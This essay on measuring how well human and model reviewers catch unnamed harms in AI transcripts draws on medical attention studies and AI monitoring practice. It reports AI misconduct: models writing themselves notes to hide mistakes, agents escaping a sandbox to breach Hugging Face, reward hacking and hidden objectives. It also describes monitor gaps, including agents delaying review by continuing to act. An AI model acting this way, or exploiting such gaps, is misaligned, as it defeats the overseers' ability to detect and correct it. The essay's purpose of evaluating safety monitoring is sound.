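In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* described three methods that the company uses together. The first is a fixed set of tests, many of which OpenAI writes after it has identified a failure. For GPT-6.2, these tests covered known problems such as bypassing restrictions, misleading users and carrying out unauthorized requests from other agents. The second is observing models during training and real use. The third is having AI agents try to provoke misbehavior, which can uncover problems that ordinary use rarely triggers. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian news summary, points out that this third method does not show how often those problems happen in practice.

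Rates from fixed tests also do not reliably match rates in real use. OpenAI found that models which often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. This is the opposite of the usual worry, that models behave better when they think they are being watched. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though their rates differed from those in production.

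OpenAI also publishes reports of individual incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* says the company warned readers not to treat six such reports as a measure of how often misalignment occurs. OpenAI does have a rate for one of the behaviors. Models working on long tasks write summaries for their own later use, and some instances of GPT-5.6 Sol used these to tell themselves to hide mistakes. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that OpenAI detected this in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored during Sol's training, and in 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. Even at the lower rate, a random sample of 10,000 summaries would contain about 27 cases. But an auditor who sampled only finished conversations with users might never see these summaries.

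OpenAI's closest current practice to a random audit is a small part of its monitoring system, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes as the company presented it in October. Simple classifiers called activation probes first look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. Anything they flag goes to a model reviewer, which reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. According to Diario TI's Spanish-language news report *OpenAI*, it does so because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment.

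Reviewing a random 5% sample is a sensible way to check for misbehavior that the probes miss. If the probes miss 100 runs that contain some new kind of misbehavior, there is a 99.4% chance that the reviewer sees at least one of them. If the reviewer flags three runs that the probes missed, OpenAI can estimate that the reviewer would have flagged about 60 such runs in total. But the sample measures the probes against the reviewer, so the estimate leaves out any harm that neither recognizes.

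OpenAI skips the probes for its most advanced training runs and for employees' use of Codex, and sends everything to the model reviewer instead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now also monitors all internal deployments where models use tools. When a reviewer reads everything, there is no sampling error, and the only remaining uncertainty is how many unfamiliar harms the reviewer recognizes.

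## How well reviewers notice problems they were not told to look for

Psychologists have often measured how many people notice something they were not looking for, and some of the most realistic experiments tested doctors. The results give the developer a rough idea of the sensitivity to expect from a reviewer asked only whether anything is wrong. Most of the doctors were searching images, though, and some of the figures apply to reading transcripts better than others.

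### Missing what is in plain view

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while concentrating on something else. In the best-known demonstration, people watch a video and count how often the players in white shirts pass a ball. About half fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding et al., 2024) reviews 14 papers that looked for the same effect in medical work.

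Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of CT images for lung nodules. The last set also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists missed it, and so did all 25 participants without medical training. Eye tracking showed that more than half of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it.

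The eye tracking is the most relevant part for transcripts, because it showed that many of the radiologists looked at the gorilla and still missed it. A reviewer can likewise read the line that contains a problem without noticing the problem. Reading a transcript from beginning to end only prevents the misses that come from never looking at the right place, as can happen with a scan.

A gorilla has no medical meaning, so experts may be right to filter it out. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, take this view of professional fingerprint analysts, who missed a large gorilla hidden in a print more often than novices did. A fairer comparison for an audit is an unexpected finding that the expert would want to know about. In another experiment that Hults and colleagues describe, 50 radiologists searched seven chest scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed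 a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three did not report the mass, and 15 did not report the lymph nodes. Years of experience reportedly made no difference. More radiologists may have missed the mass because it lay outside the chest wall, where nobody would look for a lung nodule.

Experience seems to help people notice unexpected things that they have learned to fear at work. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. Reviewers who have read many reports of AI incidents may likewise be better at noticing harms that resemble those incidents.

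An open-ended reviewer is in a better position than a radiologist searching for nodules, because anything wrong in the transcript is part of the task. Hults and colleagues would not call a miss by such a reviewer inattentional blindness, because they reserve the term for missed objects that have nothing to do with the task. In one experiment, surgeons and surgical residents watched a video of an operation in which a swab was visible near the edge of the picture. Of those who had to count the movements of two instruments, 3 of 39 noticed the swab, compared with 16 of 34 who simply watched. About 90% of both groups noticed a suture in the center. The difference in noticing the swab favors open-ended review, since going through a list of twenty categories is probably more like counting instrument movements. But more than half of those who simply watched still missed the swab.

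### General and specific questions

Reviewers may find more problems when they know what to look for. Hults and colleagues cite a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine read missed lesions in 21 of the patients. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in 55.5 of the 60 patients on average. The two groups were different people, so differences in skill may explain part of the gap.

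In two experiments on surgical navigation, the same people answered both general and specific questions about what they had noticed. In the first, 32 surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model of a head that contained a stray screw and an optic nerve in a dangerous position. The researchers then asked them four questions, starting with "Did you notice anything unusual?" and ending with whether they had noticed a screw. Only four reported anything unusual, but 13 reported the screw or the nerve when the questions became more specific. In a later version with 50 participants, 11 reported something unusual and 23 reported the screw.

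| Task | Found with a general instruction or question | Found with a specific one |
|---|---|---|
| MRI scans of 60 patients with known lesions | 65% | 92.5% |
| Camera navigation, 32 participants | 12.5% | 41% |
| Camera navigation, 50 participants | 22% | 46% |

The navigation results suggest that some people saw the screw but did not think it worth mentioning. Others may have said yes only because the question gave away the answer. If reviewers also leave out things they notice, the developer can recover some of these by asking them to report anything odd, however trivial, though the second reader will then have more false alarms to sort through. This would not help with misses like the swab, which most viewers apparently never noticed.

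Claude Opus 4.6 also did better with specific information in the SWE-bench example. A developer could measure the difference on a larger scale by having one model read the same transcripts twice, once with the open question and once with a description of the problem. If the description leads to 90 confirmed cases and the open question leads to 30 of those 90, the open question's sensitivity to that problem is at most a third, and lower if both readings missed other cases.

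### When almost every transcript is harmless

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, demonstrated this in a laboratory by having people search images for a known target. According to a later summary in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

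Radiologists in clinical practice also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service, spreading them over nine months so that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, according to the trade-press report *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and missed a much smaller share of the cancers.

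The best data on still lower rates come from a phone game in which players search simulated X-rays of luggage for 78 forbidden items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports an analysis by Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs of about 200 million searches. Players found items that appeared in more than 1% of searches 92% of the time. Thirty of the 78 items appeared in less than 0.15% of searches, and players found those only 27% of the time.

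In an audit for rare unnamed harms, reviewers don't know what the harm will look like, and nearly everything they read is harmless. If 3 in 10,000 transcripts are harmful, a person who reads 100 a day will come across a harmful one about every seven working weeks. Players of the luggage game found only 27% of items that appeared at five times that rate, and they had a list of what to look for.

We cannot simply multiply the two effects, because an unexpected finding is usually also rare, and the experiments with gorillas and breast masses probably already include some of the effect of rarity. Part of the low-prevalence effect may also be specific to fast visual tasks. Some researchers attribute it to people getting used to pressing the "nothing there" button and pressing it too soon. A reviewer who has to write a sentence about each transcript is unlikely to make that mistake, but could get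 into the habit of writing the same sentence every time.

The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback about which parts of the image the person had not yet looked at. Having two people do the search gave mixed results. Telling people to pick the item that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was present, did eliminate the effect. But it came back when other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was really a target. An audit could ask reviewers to choose the most worrying transcript in every batch of twenty, but someone would still have to decide whether it was harmful.

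Becker and colleagues tested another remedy by mixing in extra images that were certain to contain a target and telling people afterwards whether they had found it. This reduced misses among the real targets. In a further experiment, people searched for two different letters, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the extra images. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the extra images drew people's attention to features of the letter shown most often, without making them inspect more of the display.

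Planted transcripts would probably work the same way for human reviewers. They could keep reviewers alert to the kinds of harm the developer plants but do little to help them notice other kinds. They could also inflate the measured sensitivity. If one transcript in ten is a plant, reviewers come to expect problems, and their score on the plants is weak evidence of how they would do at a rate of 3 in 10,000. Evans and colleagues avoided this by inserting their cases slowly.

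Model reviewers may escape the low-prevalence effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and concluded that they missed rare targets mainly because their minds wandered. There is no obvious reason to expect the same lapses in a language model. A model that reads each transcript in a separate session also has no memory of the thousands of clean ones before it. The advantage could shrink if the developer puts many transcripts into one prompt or tells the model that problems are rare.

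### Errors that fit the text around them

The experiment closest to reading transcripts used written reports. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, gave 90 physicians four radiology reports, with three minutes for each, and asked them to describe any abnormalities. One report had an out-of-place sentence in the middle of a passage about bones. For 46 of the physicians, the sentence came from a normal eye examination, and 10 (22%) noticed it. For the other 44, it came from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 33 (75%) noticed it.

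The true detection rate may be somewhat higher, because a physician could have noticed the eye examination and not written it down, since normal pupils are not a medical abnormality. People who already knew about the study found the inserted text readily when Kates and colleagues asked them to look for it. Physicians who noticed the text also did little about it, and a transcript reviewer who responded the same way would leave an odd transcript unflagged. One physician wrote "ha, ha, ha" in the margin beside a smiley face, and only one of the 90 mentioned contacting the radiology department.

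The gap between 22% and 75% suggests that people notice an error more easily when its style or subject differs from the rest of the text. This is a problem for audits of language models, whose wrong answers are usually as fluent as their right ones. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine in an otherwise careful reply, nothing in the wording draws attention to the number, so the reviewer has to know the right dose or look it up.

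The 22% figure may differ from the rate at which people catch persuasive wrong answers, because the sentence about the pupils was misplaced rather than false, and nobody wrote it to convince anyone. People might do worse with a model's wrong answer, since it often comes with reasons to believe it. They might also do better if, unlike the physicians, they have time to check its claims.

### What record review finds in hospitals

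Hospitals want to know how often patients come to harm, much as the developer wants to know how often its AI behaves harmfully. A hospital can wait for staff to report harm, search its databases for signs of it, or have someone read the records. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared all three methods on the same 795 patients, selected at random from three large American hospitals.

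The record review used the Global Trigger Tool. Trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, go through a patient's chart looking for "triggers", such as an abnormal laboratory result or the use of an antidote. When they find one, they investigate whether the patient suffered harm, and a physician checks the result. The automated method, the Patient Safety Indicators, searches the codes that hospitals assign to each stay at discharge.

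| Method | Adverse events found | Share of all 393 found |
|---|---|---|
| Record review with triggers | 354 | 90% |
| Automated indicators | 35 | 9% |
| Voluntary reports by staff | 4 | 1% |

The 393 events are only those that at least one of the three methods found, and Classen and colleagues say that their count is probably a minimum. The three methods' figures add up to exactly 393. Either no two methods found the same event, in which case the record review missed all 39 events that the others found, or the paper credits each event to a single method. The 90% is therefore the record review's share of known harm, not its sensitivity.

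They did estimate sensitivity for one of the hospitals. A separate team led by physicians reviewed everything on file about the same patients, including their financial data and earlier medical history. Measured against that review, the trigger method identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered at least one adverse event, the automated indicators identified 5.8%, and voluntary reports identified none. Another automated system, which used many more diagnostic codes, identified 46.6%, eight times as many as the indicators but still less than half. It also wrongly flagged 9.9% of the unharmed patients, compared with 1.5% for the indicators.

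The 94.9% is the most encouraging figure for a developer planning to have people read transcripts, since it comes from experts reading long written records of real events. But conditions were favorable. A third of all admissions involved an adverse event, so the reviewers had no reason to stop expecting one. They were looking for physical injury, with a list of clues that others had developed over years of experience with such injuries. A list of clues is more open than a list of harms, because a record of an antidote being given can point to a mistake that nobody has described. A similar list for transcripts might include a blocked command, an apology or a user who suddenly changes the subject, but it would not help reviewers find a harm that leaves no such trace.

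The physicians whose full review served as the reference standard also worked from records. Both reviews would therefore miss any harm that the records did not show or that doctors of the time did not regard as harm.

According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, reviewers who use the trigger method show excellent agreement, both with one another and with their own repeated reviews. Yet reported rates of adverse events vary widely between studies, which is the starting point of *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* (Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022). Classen and colleagues found adverse events in 33.2% of admissions, while *Assessing the development and implementation of the Global Trigger Tool method* reports them in 6.6% of 14,706 records reviewed by 71 teams in 44 Sicilian hospitals. The patients and hospitals differed, so we cannot tell how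 much of this fivefold gap comes from the reviewers.

High agreement between reviewers doesn't guarantee high sensitivity. If two reviewers have learned the same triggers, they will both miss a harm that has none of them, and so they will agree on that record.

### Model reviewers, long transcripts and added context

Many transcripts of AI agents are too long for people to review in large numbers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) analyzed 6,390 transcripts of agents attempting hacking exercises. Most contained between 100 and 800 messages, and many had more than 10,000 words. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need at least 40 minutes to read a transcript of that many words, and much of the text is code.

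AISI's staff first read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks. They had no fixed list of problems but paid particular attention to signs of software faults and underperformance. They found behavior that they could then count. For example, one model had been typing refusals into the tool for submitting answers. About 30% of its transcripts had around 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were versions of the same refusal.

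To measure such patterns, AISI used keyword searches and had a language model label the agents' messages. The labeling model saw one message at a time and chose from a fixed set of labels, so it could not report a problem that had no label or that only emerged over several messages. AISI calls this approach rudimentary and did not check the labels against human judgment. Its results therefore show what open reading can discover, but not how much either method missed.

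*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether AI auditors do better with more background material. It used Petri, a tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays both the user and the environment. A second model, the target, acts in that scenario, and a judge scores the transcript. The results give no estimate of a reviewer's sensitivity, because these auditors try to provoke bad behavior, whereas a reviewer in a random audit only reads a record of what has already happened.

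Context can strongly affect an automated audit. Slater and colleagues gave auditors either a real codebase, meant to make the scenarios more realistic, or transcripts of the target model on a related benchmark. They tested three kinds of misbehavior with four pairings of auditor and target, usually running 20 audits for each combination. The clearest effect was on reward hacking, which they defined as using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. When Grok 4.5 audited another copy of itself, the average reward hacking score was 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 10. It fell to 1.3 with the codebase and rose to 9.1 with the transcripts. Neither resource had a consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful instructions.

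The transcripts mattered less than expected. Slater and colleagues had included the benchmark's abstract to explain where the transcripts came from, but giving auditors the abstract alone produced most of the same increase. With another research group's description of reward hacking, adding the transcripts made no clear difference, while a library of codebases still lowered scores in three of the four pairings.

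The abstract probably helped because it told auditors more about the behavior and how to provoke it. A description of a problem may also help reviewers, but only by changing what they recognize, since they cannot change what is in the transcript. The developer should decide what background material reviewers get before the count begins and keep it the same from month to month. Otherwise, the effect of new instructions could be mistaken for a change in the model's behavior.

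The experiment also had practical problems that would affect an audit. Slater and colleagues planned to use Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, but it refused too often, so they replaced it with a panel of three other models. Two transcripts were too long for one of the three. The panel agreed moderately on the behavior scores (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 to 0.75, where 1 is full agreement).

Refusals are a particular problem for an audit that finds nothing wrong, because a model reviewer is more likely to refuse a transcript with dangerous content than an ordinary one. Suppose the reviewer refuses 20 of 10,000 transcripts and finds nothing wrong with the rest. If the developer counts the 20 as clean, it reports an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the rate of harmful transcripts. If all 20 were harmful, the bound would be about 29 in 10,000. People could read those 20 transcripts in an afternoon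 to find out how many were harmful.

### Plausible values of sensitivity

The upper bound on harm is the simple rule's figure divided by sensitivity, so each measured detection rate implies a bound. The table shows the bound that 10,000 clean transcripts would give if reviewers noticed harms as often as the participants noticed each of these things.

| What people had to notice | Share who noticed, or share found | Upper bound on harm, per 10,000 transcripts |
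|---|---|---|
| Adverse events in hospital records, with triggers | 95% | 3.2 |
| Lesions in a routine read of MRI scans | 65% | 4.6 |
| A swab in a surgical video, with no other task | 47% | 6.4 |
| A breast mass during a search for lung nodules | 34% | 8.8 |
| Very rare items in the luggage game | 27% | 11 |
| A misplaced sentence in a radiology report | 22% | 14 |
| A gorilla during a search for lung nodules | 17% | 18 |

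A sensitivity between about 0.2 and 0.7 seems plausible for human reviewers when the harm is one they would recognize once they paid attention to it. That gives a limit of roughly 4 to 15 in 10,000. Trained reviewers with good clues might do better, but sensitivity could also be lower. In one online survey that Hults and colleagues include, only 34 of 699 anesthesiologists and residents mentioned a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray when asked to comment on the case. A sensitivity that low would put the limit at about 62 in 10,000.

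All of these figures concern things that somebody already knew about. The researchers chose the gorilla and the misplaced sentence because anyone shown them would agree that they did not belong. People may not agree so readily about a harm that nobody has named. A reviewer in March could have read a conversation in which a chatbot encouraged someone to cut off a relative, thought carefully, and judged the advice sound. The attention experiments don't measure how often reviewers miss a harm in this way, and for some harms the sensitivity could be zero.

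For model reviewers, the range is even less certain. The human figures could underestimate how much models notice, because models may not be affected by mind wandering or by expectations built up over weeks of clean transcripts. But models also share errors and have trouble noticing omissions, so the figures could instead be overestimates. Neither AISI nor Slater and colleagues measured how many problems a model finds when it reads real transcripts with an open question. A developer would need to test its own reviewer with both an open question and a specific one, using transcripts of realistic length in which problems are about as rare as in real traffic.

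## Whether sensitivity to unnamed harms can be measured

To measure sensitivity, the developer needs transcripts that it knows to be harmful, but a harm it knows about is no longer unnamed. The available methods therefore all rely on a substitute, such as a harm that the developer knows about but the reviewer does not.

*How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking was reviewing 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, with access to everything the agents had seen and done. The monitor had flagged every problem that employees reported on their own, as well as others. But OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure the false-negative rate (the share of misbehavior that the monitor misses) on open-ended real traffic. In December, OpenAI still described how well its alignment measurements generalize to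 unfamiliar situations as a central research question.

### Planted transcripts

In the simplest test, someone outside the review team prepares transcripts containing harms that the reviewers' instructions do not mention, then plants them without telling reviewers what kind of harm they contain or how many such transcripts to expect. The share that reviewers flag is their sensitivity to unnamed harms.

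The developer can get these transcripts in three ways. It can reuse misbehavior from real deployments, such as agents tampering with the code that scored their work. These transcripts are the most realistic, but they include only what somebody noticed, so they probably make reviewers look better than they are. It can put a model in an artificial situation designed to elicit misbehavior, although the model may misbehave in only one run in a hundred, and the situation may not resemble ordinary use. Or it can instruct a model to misbehave and then delete the instruction from the transcript.

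Deleting the instruction lets the developer produce almost any kind of harm it can think of, but the transcripts can still contain signs of the instruction. A model told to steal data while fixing a bug may write that it has finished the main task and will now start on its "side task". No agent in ordinary use would write that. A reviewer that flags the phrase has detected the experiment, and may still miss a real theft. The developer therefore has to check the planted transcripts for such signs before using them.

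OpenAI tests its internal monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, according to Diario TI. One recorded incident is the July 2026 attack, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. When OpenAI replayed the agents' behavior with its current monitors running, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape. In the real incident, the agents did not breach Hugging Face's systems until more than 30 hours later. This is a good result for an attack of that kind, but OpenAI had greatly expanded its monitoring because of this incident, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the replay.

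Monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol also caught significantly more than monitors based on two other models in the same family. OpenAI acknowledges that this was partly because it had optimized the monitoring instructions for Sol. Sensitivity therefore depends on both the model and its instructions, so the developer has to measure it again after changing either one.

A replay is harder to score than a stored transcript if the model has to act again. In OpenAI's replay with its long-running model, the model did not always repeat its earlier misbehavior, partly because its behavior is random and partly because OpenAI could not rebuild the environments perfectly. If the monitor flags nothing in such a run, it may have missed misbehavior or there may have been none, and someone has to read the run to find out which.

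The planted transcripts should also pass through the same system as real ones. METR, an AI safety organization, and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the version of OpenAI's monitoring that was in place until July 21. Diario TI reports that they found about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, because the system did not review the points at which an agent condenses its earlier work. The monitor also ran only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could delay review by continuing to act. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of these weaknesses. A developer that tested the same reviewer on saved transcripts would have missed them and overestimated the sensitivity of the whole procedure.

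### Auditing games

People who prepare planted transcripts have to decide what is wrong with them, and may choose problems that are already familiar. An auditing game is more like a real search, because one team trains a flaw into a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the automatic scorers that replace human ratings in training. One of these supposed errors was a preference for recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it did not belong. Three of the four teams that audited the model worked out its hidden objective, and all three could inspect its internal activity and training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

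AI agents have done worse on the same game. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent identified the objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many parallel attempts raised the figure to 42%.

*AuditBench* (2026) extends the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as excessive deference to the user or a secret loyalty to a particular country. The models do not admit to the behavior when asked directly. An AI investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behavior into the model. Behaviors trained in through invented documents were easier to find than those trained in through examples of the behavior itself. This makes it risky to apply a success rate from one set of deliberately flawed models to flaws that arise by accident.

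A related objection to the original game is that the main tool for reading the model's internal activity had largely served to search for incriminating training data, according to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, a review of recent research. A model that goes wrong by accident may have no training document that describes the fault. The review reports that a newer tool has since succeeded without access to the training data, which answers part of the criticism.

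These success rates do not estimate the sensitivity of a random audit. The teams knew that something was wrong with the model, so they could keep looking until they found it. They could also choose what to ask and test a suspicion by asking again. A reviewer in a random audit has one transcript, usually a harmless one, and cannot ask the model anything. The reviewer's task is easier in one respect, since the teams had to explain the model's objective and a reviewer only has to notice that something is wrong. A reviewer could flag a strange recipe without knowing why it included chocolate, but it seems more likely that they would take the chocolate for a matter of taste.

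A developer could adapt the game to random audits by giving auditors only sampled transcripts. One team would train a flaw into a model so that it appeared in, say, one transcript in 1,000, then have the model respond to ordinary requests. A sample of 10,000 transcripts would contain about ten cases. The auditors would also receive samples from unaltered models, so they could not assume that every sample contained a flaw. Each game would show whether the review detects one unannounced flaw, so a developer would need to run many games with very different flaws to learn much about how well the review detects flaws in general.

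### Held-out kinds of harm

In another test, the developer removes one kind of harm from the list in the reviewer's instructions and checks whether the reviewer still flags transcripts that contain it. Suppose a model reviewer flags 90 of 100 transcripts in which an agent misstates the work it has done, but flags 60 of the same 100 when its instructions omit that harm. The omission lowers its sensitivity to the harm from 90% to 60%. The developer then restores the item and repeats the test for each of the others on the list.

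The developer also has to delete related categories. OpenAI's 20 categories include misrepresenting completed work, misstating the output of tools and concealing uncertainty. If the developer deletes only the first, a reviewer may flag the same transcripts under one of the others, and the test would show only that the categories overlap. It is better to delete all the honesty categories at once and see how the reviewer judges a dishonest transcript.

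With this method, the sample size is the number of kinds of harm, not the number of transcripts. If a developer held out each of 20 kinds in turn and the reviewer recognized all of them, the developer could be 95% confident that the reviewer would recognize at least 86% of kinds. If the reviewer recognized only 10, that lower limit would be 30%. Thousands more examples of the same 20 kinds would not improve either figure. Both figures also assume that the 20 were randomly selected from all kinds of harm, which is clearly untrue, since they were listed because people had noticed them and thought them important.

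The bigger weakness is that a reviewer model can still draw on its training to recognize a harm that its instructions omit. A model trained on thousands of articles about deceptive chatbots, for example, has learned what deception is. This test therefore measures how well a reviewer recognizes familiar harms without a reminder.

A stricter version uses harms that people described only after the reviewer's training had ended. Suppose researchers describe a new harm in September 2026. The developer takes a model whose training data stop in early 2026, gives it several hundred transcripts, some of which contain the new harm, and asks whether anything is wrong with each one. The harm had no name in anything the model had read, so the model's detection rate directly measures its sensitivity to a harm that was unnamed at the time.

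Nobody appears to have published such a test for a range of harms. Williams and colleagues came closest with their check on calculator hacking, but it covered only one behavior, which OpenAI already knew about. Yang and colleagues withheld some kinds of misbehavior from a small model's final round of training, though its earlier training data could have described them. The git log example from Zhong and colleagues shows what a failure might look like, but it involves only one action and one reviewer.

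A company that keeps its old models could run the test fairly cheaply, and the results could help settle whether better reviewers will close the gap. The company would test several generations of models on the same newly described harm, all trained before the description appeared. If each generation flagged more cases than the one before, that would be good evidence that greater capability helps with unnamed harms. Sheahan's comparison of judges cannot settle this, because human experts had already labeled all the problems in it.

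Even the strict test is retrospective, so it can use only harms that someone eventually discovered, which are probably easier to recognize than the rest. The date of discovery can also be unclear. People may have complained about a behavior on a forum for a year before a researcher named it, and the old model may have been trained on those complaints.

### Two independent reviewers

Capture-recapture estimates the number of missed harms without any known examples. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, tag them and release them, then make a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch has tags, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of the fish in the lake.

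In an audit, two reviewers read the same transcripts without seeing each other's flags. Suppose reviewer A finds 12 harmful transcripts, reviewer B finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. A found 8 of B's 10, so A's sensitivity seems to be 80%. If A's 12 are 80% of the total, the total is 15. In general, the estimate is

N = A × B / (number found by both) = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together the reviewers found 14 different transcripts (12 + 10 − 8), so the estimate is that both missed one. The method looks ideal for unnamed harms because the developer did not have to know in advance what the harms were.

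But the calculation assumes that A is as likely to find the transcripts that B missed as the ones that B found. Suppose the sample contains another 15 harmful transcripts, all of a kind that neither reviewer recognizes. The true total is now 30, but neither reviewer's list changes, so the estimate is still 15.

This can happen even if the reviewers don't share a complete blind spot. If some harms are easier to see than others, both reviewers will tend to find the easy ones. Their lists then overlap more than they would by chance, which inflates the method's estimate of sensitivity. The table shows the effect for 100 harmful transcripts and two equally good reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.56. Hossain and colleagues measured that correlation among three frontier models, although on a different task.

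| Sensitivity of each reviewer | Found by at least one | Estimated total | Estimated number missed by both | Actual number missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94 | 94 | 0 | 6 |
| 50% | 61 | 64 | 3 | 39 |
| 10% | 14 | 17 | 3 | 86 |

The method's error is small when reviewers are good and largest when their sensitivity is low. If they catch one harm in ten, as they might with unnamed harms, the estimated total is about a sixth of the true one. The developer would have no warning of this, because both of the last two rows give the same reassuring estimate of three missed transcripts.

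OpenAI's comparison with employee reports has the same difficulty. The monitor flagged everything that employees had independently reported, so capture-recapture estimates a total equal to the monitor's own count, with nothing missed. But employees mostly report what is conspicuous or gets in their way, and a monitor is likely to flag those cases too. The result is therefore weak evidence that the monitor catches misbehavior employees would not have noticed.

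Choosing reviewers who work differently reduces the problem. One could be a person and the other a model, or one could read the audited model's reasoning while the other sees only its actions. But reviewers who specialize too much can cause the opposite error. If one is good with code and the other with emotional conversations, they may find almost none of the same harms, and the formula's estimate would then be much too high. The developer cannot tell from the two lists alone whether the estimate is too high or too low.

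Capture-recapture also gives no estimate when neither reviewer finds any harms, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. It is most useful when the reviewers have already found a fair number of harms and the developer wants to know whether a third reviewer would be worth the cost.

### A deeper second look

In two-stage review, a quick first reviewer reads everything, and a slower, more careful one reads a random share of what the first reviewer passed. Let F be the number of harms that the first review found and the second reader confirmed. Let g be the share of passed transcripts that go to the careful reviewer, and k the number of harms the careful reviewer finds among them. Each of these stands for 1/g missed harms, so the estimates are

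missed harms = k / g

sensitivity of the first review = F / (F + k/g)

Suppose the first review of a million transcripts yields 60 confirmed harms. A careful reviewer then reads a random 5% of the rest and finds two more. That suggests the first review missed about 2/0.05 = 40 harms, so it caught 60 of about 100, or 60%. This estimate is rough because it depends on only two findings. A 95% interval for the number missed runs from about 5 to 144, which corresponds to a sensitivity between 29% and 93%. Even if the careful reviewer had found nothing, the first review could still have missed as many as 60 harms, which would make its sensitivity only 50%.

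The developer can improve on rereading a flat 5% of transcripts by rereading more of those that seemed doubtful. If the first reviewer gives each transcript a severity score, the developer might reread half of those just under the threshold and 1% of those that scored zero. Each missed harm found in the doubtful group then counts as two in the estimate, and each one found in the zero group counts as 100. This works well for harms that the first reviewer half noticed. Unnamed harms are more likely to be in the zero group, where most audits would find none and each one found would add 100 to the estimate.

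OpenAI takes a second look of this kind when it sends a random 5% of unflagged traffic to its model reviewer to learn whether its activation probes miss unknown forms of misalignment. It outlined the system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026). According to Diario TI, OpenAI has tuned the probes to catch as many cases as possible, even if this causes false alarms.

Because the probes in this design respond to internal activity and the reviewer reads text, the two stages are less likely to share blind spots than two models that read the same text.

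The estimate still leaves out whatever the second reviewer fails to recognize. If the careful reviewer in the example above caught only half of the harms the first review missed, there would be 80 missed harms instead of 40, and the first review's sensitivity would be 43%.

A developer can check the reviewer by sending a random sample of the activity it clears to a more thorough stage of review. OpenAI's system already has a candidate, an investigative agent that can read an agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment. According to NDTV Profit, this agent normally examines activity that the reviewer has flagged. If it also examined a random sample of unflagged activity, its findings would show how much the reviewer misses. Whatever the last stage misses would still go unmeasured, because nothing more thorough would check it.

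OpenAI says it evaluates the monitoring through audits of current internal traffic, red-teaming, and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The audits are the most relevant to unnamed harms because they examine traffic in which nobody has planted anything. Diario TI notes that the company did not publish numerical detection rates, so outsiders cannot put a value of s for these monitors into the formula for the bound.

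A second look is especially weak after a clean audit. Suppose reviewers find no harm in 10,000 transcripts, and experts then spend an hour on each of a random 500 and also find none. If the experts never miss anything, the developer can be 95% confident that at most 0.6% of the transcripts are harmful. This limit comes from applying the rule of three to the 500 transcripts alone. To support a limit of 3 in 10,000 without relying on the first reviewers, the experts would have to read all 10,000.

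### Deciding what counts as a miss

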